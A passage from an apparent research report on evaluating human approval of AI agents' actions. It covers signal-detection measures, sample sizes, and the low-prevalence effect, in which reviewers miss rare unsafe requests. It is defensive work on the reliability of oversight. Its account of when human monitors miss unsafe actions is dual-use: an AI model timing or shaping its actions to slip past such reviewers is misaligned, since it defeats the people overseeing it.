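If people give their confidence as a percentage, researchers can compare it with the outcomes using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated chance of being right and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Hossain and colleagues' participants scored 0.210 with the plainest prompt and 0.143 with the consequence-based one, so their confidence matched the outcomes somewhat better with the consequence-based prompt.

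### Why the catch rate is not enough

The share of planted errors caught can mislead on its own, because a bookkeeper who refuses every payment catches them all but also blocks every correct payment. Overall accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. If one payment in 100 is wrong, a bookkeeper who approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches no errors.

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well people distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones and how readily they refuse actions in general. Both are calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of unsafe actions that people refuse, which is 100% minus the unsafe approval rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that they refuse.

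The theory treats each request as giving the person some impression of danger. Unsafe requests look more dangerous on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the person refuses anything above a personal cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the person leans towards approving. The formulas are:

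d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Spreadsheets have a function for this.

With the plainest of Hossain and colleagues' four prompts, people refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45.0%) and 10 of 120 safe ones (8.3%). The corresponding z values are −0.126 and −1.383. Discrimination is therefore −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.26, and bias is −(−0.126 − 1.383) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The same calculation for all four prompts gives:

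| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| The exact details as well | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| The user's limits and a full log as well | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

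Discrimination rose at each step, but people also became more willing to refuse requests, which could account for much of the fall in the unsafe approval rate. A group with the discrimination of the first row and the bias of the last would approve about 33% of unsafe requests, compared with the observed 55% in the first row and 24% in the last. It would also refuse 21% of safe requests, while the group that saw the last prompt refused 14%.

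The evidence is also stronger for the change in bias than for the change in sensitivity. Between the first and last prompts, c fell by 0.57 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84), while d′ rose by 0.52 (95% interval −0.02 to 1.06). These intervals treat every decision as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A retailer may want people to be more ready to refuse requests if an unsafe payment costs far more than a delayed one. But a red banner might have the same effect without helping anyone understand the request, so a team should know whether its interface has improved people's understanding or only made them readier to refuse.

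The table pools everyone's decisions, which tends to understate discrimination when some people are much more cautious than others. Calculating d′ for each person avoids this but fails for perfect scores, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction replaces a perfect score on N cases with 1 − 1/(2N), and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. With six unsafe and six safe requests per person, nobody's d′ could then exceed 2.77, and the values would be very coarse.

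Anthropic compared testers with automated review but did not publish how many harmless commands the testers refused, so nobody outside the company can calculate d′, a measure of how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If they refused 3% of the harmless ones, the share of prompts that ordinary users reject, their d′ was about 0.8. If they refused 13.6% of the harmless ones too, it was zero.

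### How many people a test needs

The unsafe approval rate was 32.5% with the full log and 24.2% with the consequence-based prompt. To find out how many unsafe cases could reliably show such a difference, researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number needed in each group is approximately:

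(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.325 × 0.675 + 0.242 × 0.758] ÷ (0.325 − 0.242)² ≈ 460

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 120 unsafe cases in each group, the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of this size. About 36 cases per group would have been enough to detect the much larger gap between the plainest prompt and the best one.

The figure of 460 is based on the assumption that every decision is independent. But cautious people tend to refuse more requests than trusting people, so six decisions by one person provide less information than one decision from each of six people. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of unsafe cases per person and ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The values of ρ below are illustrative.

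| Similarity (ρ) | Unsafe cases per group | People per group, with six cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 920 | 154 |

The study had 20 people per group. With a ρ of 0.2, raising the number of cases per person from six to 20 reduces the people needed only from 154 to 111, and longer sessions make people tired. A team can also have each person use both screens with different cases, so that differences between cautious and trusting people affect the comparison much less. Half the people should start with each screen, because what they learn on the first may affect how they use the second.

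### When errors are rare

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' test were unsafe. A useful agent makes far fewer mistakes, and people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

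Experts show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms there, 27% compared with 20%, though chance could explain that difference. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to try hard in the clinic, where they believed all the patients were real.

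Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was there, but their ability to tell whether one was present didn't change reliably. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in people's inclination to answer "no", so the average shift may be too high. If approval prompts work the same way, a test in which the agent is wrong half the time gives a reasonable estimate of how well people distinguish its mistakes from correct actions, but underestimates how often they would approve unsafe actions when mistakes are rare.

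The radiologists' figures suggest how much these results overstate performance in real use. By the formula above, their bias moved by 0.44 towards "no cancer" between the laboratory and the clinic. If people using the consequence-based prompt shifted as much towards approving and kept their d′ of 1.77, they would approve about 40% of unsafe requests instead of 24%. They would have good reason to approve more. At the study's rates, someone who answered 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, would refuse about eight unsafe requests and 140 safe ones, and few people would keep refusing so much harmless work.

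The effect could be larger or smaller for agents, because reading an approval prompt differs from searching a picture. Caruso and colleagues found bigger shifts in experiments that told people after each decision whether they were right. People who approve an agent's actions rarely find out so quickly, so the effect could be smaller for them. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, which could affect someone reading prompts just as easily.

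How often each kind of error occurs may matter as well as the total number of errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A bookkeeper who often sees duplicate invoices may therefore become good at finding them but still miss a fraudulent account number that appears once a year.

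Testing at realistic error rates takes a long time. If one request in 100 is unsafe, each group must make 46,000 decisions to see 460 unsafe requests, which takes more than 420 hours at 33 seconds per decision. A team can instead plant a single error in each person's session, as Anthropic did. This also makes the test's purpose harder to guess, but it requires hundreds of people. A smaller team could run the same test twice, with errors in 50% of cases and then in 10%. If people miss a much larger share of the errors at 10%, the team should expect them to miss even more in daily use, where errors are rarer.

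A company can also plant errors in daily work, as Evans and colleagues did. Airports already do this by projecting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and screeners who find too few have to take more training. However, planting errors frequently enough changes the behaviour being measured. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed 50 extra searches that all contained a target into 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which contained one. People then found more of the targets in the ordinary searches. The benefit came from making targets seem more common, and it depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones.

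A retailer that wants to measure how well bookkeepers normally catch mistakes should plant errors rarely. To keep them alert, it should plant errors more often and vary them. Having a second person check the same work may be just as effective, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image.

### What different kinds of study can show

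| Study | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test with planted errors | Whether one design leads people to catch more than another | Low stakes, unfamiliar work and usually too many errors |
| Vendor experiment | The same, often with many more people | The vendor chooses what to compare and publish |
| Errors planted in real work | How many errors people catch under normal conditions | Slow, and needs consent and safeguards |
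| Usage logs | What people do over months of real work | The right answer is usually unknown, and people choose their own settings |
| Interviews | Why people check or don't | People can't describe lapses they never noticed |

Only studies that assign designs at random can show that a design caused a difference. In Anthropic's logs, people chose for themselves between automated review and manual approval, so the lower rate of harm under automated review is a good reason to run an experiment but doesn't show that automated review caused it.

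Interviews are most useful before a test, when they can help researchers choose what to test. Dissanayake and colleagues chose programming for their experiment because their interviewees most readily described lapses in that work. One interviewee said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Because people can miss their own lapses in this way, interviews can't measure how often they happen.

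### Measures that don't count errors

Approval rates are easy to collect because products record approvals automatically, but they don't show whether people catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose two people each answer 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous. One refuses only the ten dangerous prompts. The other misreads and refuses ten harmless ones, and approves all the dangerous ones. Both people have an approval rate of 99%.

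The screen people find easiest to use can be one on which they miss many of the agent's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues measured how demanding people found their task, using a standard workload questionnaire scored out of 100. The plainest prompt was the least demanding, scoring 27.3 compared with 43.0 for the consequence-based one, but people approved 55% of unsafe requests when using it. Satisfaction still matters, because people turn off prompts that annoy them, but a team should use it to choose between designs that help people catch about the same number of errors.

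Confidence is also a poor substitute for testing whether people catch mistakes, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were usually confident about the errors they missed. It becomes useful once researchers know which answers were right. A screen where people are often confidently wrong needs fixing before one where they are wrong but hesitant, because a hesitant person may still ask a colleague before paying.
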